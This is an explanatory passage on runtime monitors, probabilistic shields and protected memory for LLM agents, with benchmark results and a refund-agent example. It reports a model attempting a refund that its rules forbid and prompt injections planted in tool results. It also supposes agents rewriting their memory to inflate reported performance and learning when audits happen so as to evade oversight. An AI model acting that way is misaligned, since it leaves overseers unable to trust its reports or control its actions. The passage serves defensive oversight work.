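They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others.

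| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure written in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the written procedure blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a monitor that blocks violations doesn't make a weak agent more capable. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, which develops the software ContrAgent grew out of.

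Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, but their outer layer keeps the full list of tool calls and results, along with relevant facts from the tools' databases. In one of their retail tests, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. The store's rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had these rules in its prompt but tried to send the money to PayPal anyway. The outer layer looked up the original payment method and blocked the refund.

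Overall, the layer raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. When the layer rejects a call, it makes the model try again, so a blocked mistake doesn't have to end the task. Newer models may follow written rules more reliably than these 2025 models, but the layer's guarantee doesn't depend on how reliably the model follows them.

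### Shields and permitted risk

A shield uses a model of the environment to block or replace dangerous actions. If the harm must never happen, the shield is just the list of allowed actions from the removal procedure, so it keeps no state. It also never interferes with a policy that is already safe.

A shield that permits some risk may need to record what the agent has done. Suppose a robot comes to two icy bridges, each with a 10% chance of an accident and a safe detour. Crossing both gives a 19% risk. If the limit is 15%, the shield can let the robot cross the second bridge every time only if the robot took the detour around the first. The shield therefore needs one bit to record whether the robot crossed the first bridge, unless the limit is 0% or at least 19%.

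Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for limits strictly between 0% and 100%, even a complete record is sometimes not enough. In an example like theirs, a robot enters a left or a right room according to a fair coin. Each room has a lever that floods the building, and the chance of a flood must be at most 50%. A robot that would pull the lever in only one room, whether left or right, is within the limit, but one that would pull it in either room floods the building every time.

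The shield observes only the room the robot enters. If it allows both levers, it lets the third robot break the limit, but if it blocks one, it interferes with a robot that was within the limit. A log of the run can't show whether a robot is within the limit, because it doesn't record what the robot would have done in the other room.

One of the shields that Heck and colleagues study keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added. For each step, it multiplies the chance of reaching that step by how much riskier the agent's choice is than the safest one. Pulling the left lever adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and so does pulling the right one. Each is within the limit, so the shield allows both, and the third robot floods the building every time. Anyone can read this counter, and its arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't enforce the limit.

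*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by making the agent commit in advance. The shield adds a permitted risk to the state, and with each action the agent also chooses the permitted risk for every possible next state. Before the coin toss, the robot could choose 100% for the left room and 0% for the right, or 50% for each, but the average can't exceed 50%. The shield then limits the robot to the risk it chose for the room it enters. Any policy that uses only this enlarged state is safe inside the shield.

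*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a similar enlarged state for rules that contain one probability inside another. For example, a rule might require that, with 90% probability, the robot always stays in places from which its chance of a later accident is at most 1%.

A shield must also leave the agent at least one allowed choice. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as an automaton for the memory plus a list of allowed choices, and proves that an agent can always keep complying if the shield never blocks every choice. A refund agent meets this condition because it can always decline.

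### What a monitor misses

A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can measure what the rule is about. It can check a refund's amount and order number, but no tool call shows how misleading a piece of advice is. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails and other tool results contain malicious instructions. Across 22 models, ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of those attacks asked only for a harmful text reply.

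Someone also has to write the monitor's rules in advance, and results depend heavily on how well those rules fit the risks. Two teams tested monitors on R-Judge, a set of 571 records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used five general rules, such as requiring approval before a deletion, and caught 23.6% of the unsafe records. Xiao and colleagues caught 87.0% with rules based on the benchmark's own list of risks. A designer without such a list should probably expect a rate closer to 23.6%.

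When ContrAgent checked recorded runs from SOPBench, it caught about 75% of the unsafe ones. Giving it perfect information about the most important fact in each run raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the remaining failures came from gaps in the rules.

The record has to contain the events that the rule depends on. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined contained an explicit approval, so a rule against transfers without approval would flag every transfer. They did better with a rule that used history the runs did contain. It flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account records. This reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but it also lowered the share of successful attacks detected from 79.2% to 70.0%.

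### Protecting the record

An agent that relies on an outside record is only as reliable as that record. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose environment can change their memory. An agent with unlimited computing power could sometimes detect such a change, because a memory that contains an action its deterministic policy would never have taken must be false.

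But the environment can avoid this mistake by letting the agent act for a while, then deleting the most recent part of the history and changing the last observation that remains. Every action left in memory is one the agent would have taken, so the agent finds nothing wrong, and the environment can keep doing this forever. A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that some agents could still be deceived infinitely often.

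They also give an environment in which remembering nothing useful is worse for a deterministic agent than for a random one. The environment records the agent's second action and keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same content. From then on, it gives 1 point whenever the agent's action differs from the recorded one. A deterministic agent always repeats that action and scores nothing. With two possible actions, an agent that chooses by coin toss averages half a point per step.

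The refund table has the same weakness. If someone changes a "yes" to a "no", the table still looks normal, and the gateway allows a second refund. An overseer can catch this by comparing the table with a record that the same person can't change, such as the payment company's. False entries can also come from outsiders, because agents read emails and web pages written by strangers. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend that a monitor trust a fact only if it came from a lookup the agent actually made.

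DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes four principles for agents' memories of past events:

- people can interpret them;
- users can add or delete them;
- users can detach them from the rest of the system;
- the agent can't edit them.

The last principle is meant to stop an agent from improving its reported performance by rewriting its memory of what it did. It also suits the refund agent, which should be able to request refunds but not change the table. DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users edit memories and keeping them accurate. An employee who deletes an entry from the refund table makes a second refund possible. One solution is to let employees correct a mistake only by adding a new entry, so the old one stays visible.

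### Other memory the agent may keep

The refund table records everything needed to enforce the refund rule, but the agent may remember much more. It could keep notes on which customers complain the most and treat those customers differently. The refund limit would still hold because the gateway doesn't use the agent's notes, but an overseer reading the table wouldn't see them.

An agent could use some of this extra memory to evade oversight. DeChant warns that an agent could learn from experience when safety audits tend to happen and what they cover. He also points out that developers can withhold an agent's own history more easily than most other information, because the agent can't look it up on the internet.

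An agent's environment can also serve as memory without anyone intending it to. In another of their grid experiments, Martin and colleagues let each agent's movements leave a slowly fading trail. The agents were not instructed to use the trail, but an agent with 256 weights per action and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one. Similarly, a software agent might pick up information from drafts or file names it left earlier, even if its official memory is empty.

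A developer can rule this out only by controlling everything that lasts from one step to the next. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a "regular agent" as one whose software restricts all lasting information that can affect its later decisions to a finite set of states. Standard tools can then calculate the chance that a finite model of the agent and its environment reaches an unsafe state. If the agent can read and write memory without limit, some questions about its behaviour become undecidable. Most agents that keep free-form notes would not be regular unless the developer limited the notes and counted them as part of the state.

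### Checking a claimed guarantee

Suppose a company says that its agent never refunds an order twice. An overseer can first ask which past events the agent's next action has to depend on. Here, the same request must succeed if the order hasn't been refunded and fail if it has, so something in the system has to differ between the two cases. If nobody at the company can say what that is, either the claim is false or it is true only because the agent also refuses legitimate refunds.

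The overseer then needs to know where the record is and who can change it. Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve facts about each event, including the time, who acted, where the information came from, which approval applied, and the state before and after. From this log, the overseer can independently rebuild the refund table and compare it with the one the gateway uses.

A correct table is useful only if the agent's actions follow it. To test this, the overseer can change one entry from "no" to "yes" in a test copy of the system and resend the same refund request, which should now fail. The request should still fail every time if the overseer leaves the entry at "yes" and changes everything else, such as the customer's message, the agent's notes or the underlying model.

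If refunds depend on the table only through the model's judgement, these tests give limited assurance. Even 300 independent trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in similar cases is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If a gateway makes the decision, the overseer can read the few lines of code that check the table and confirm that no refund can bypass them.
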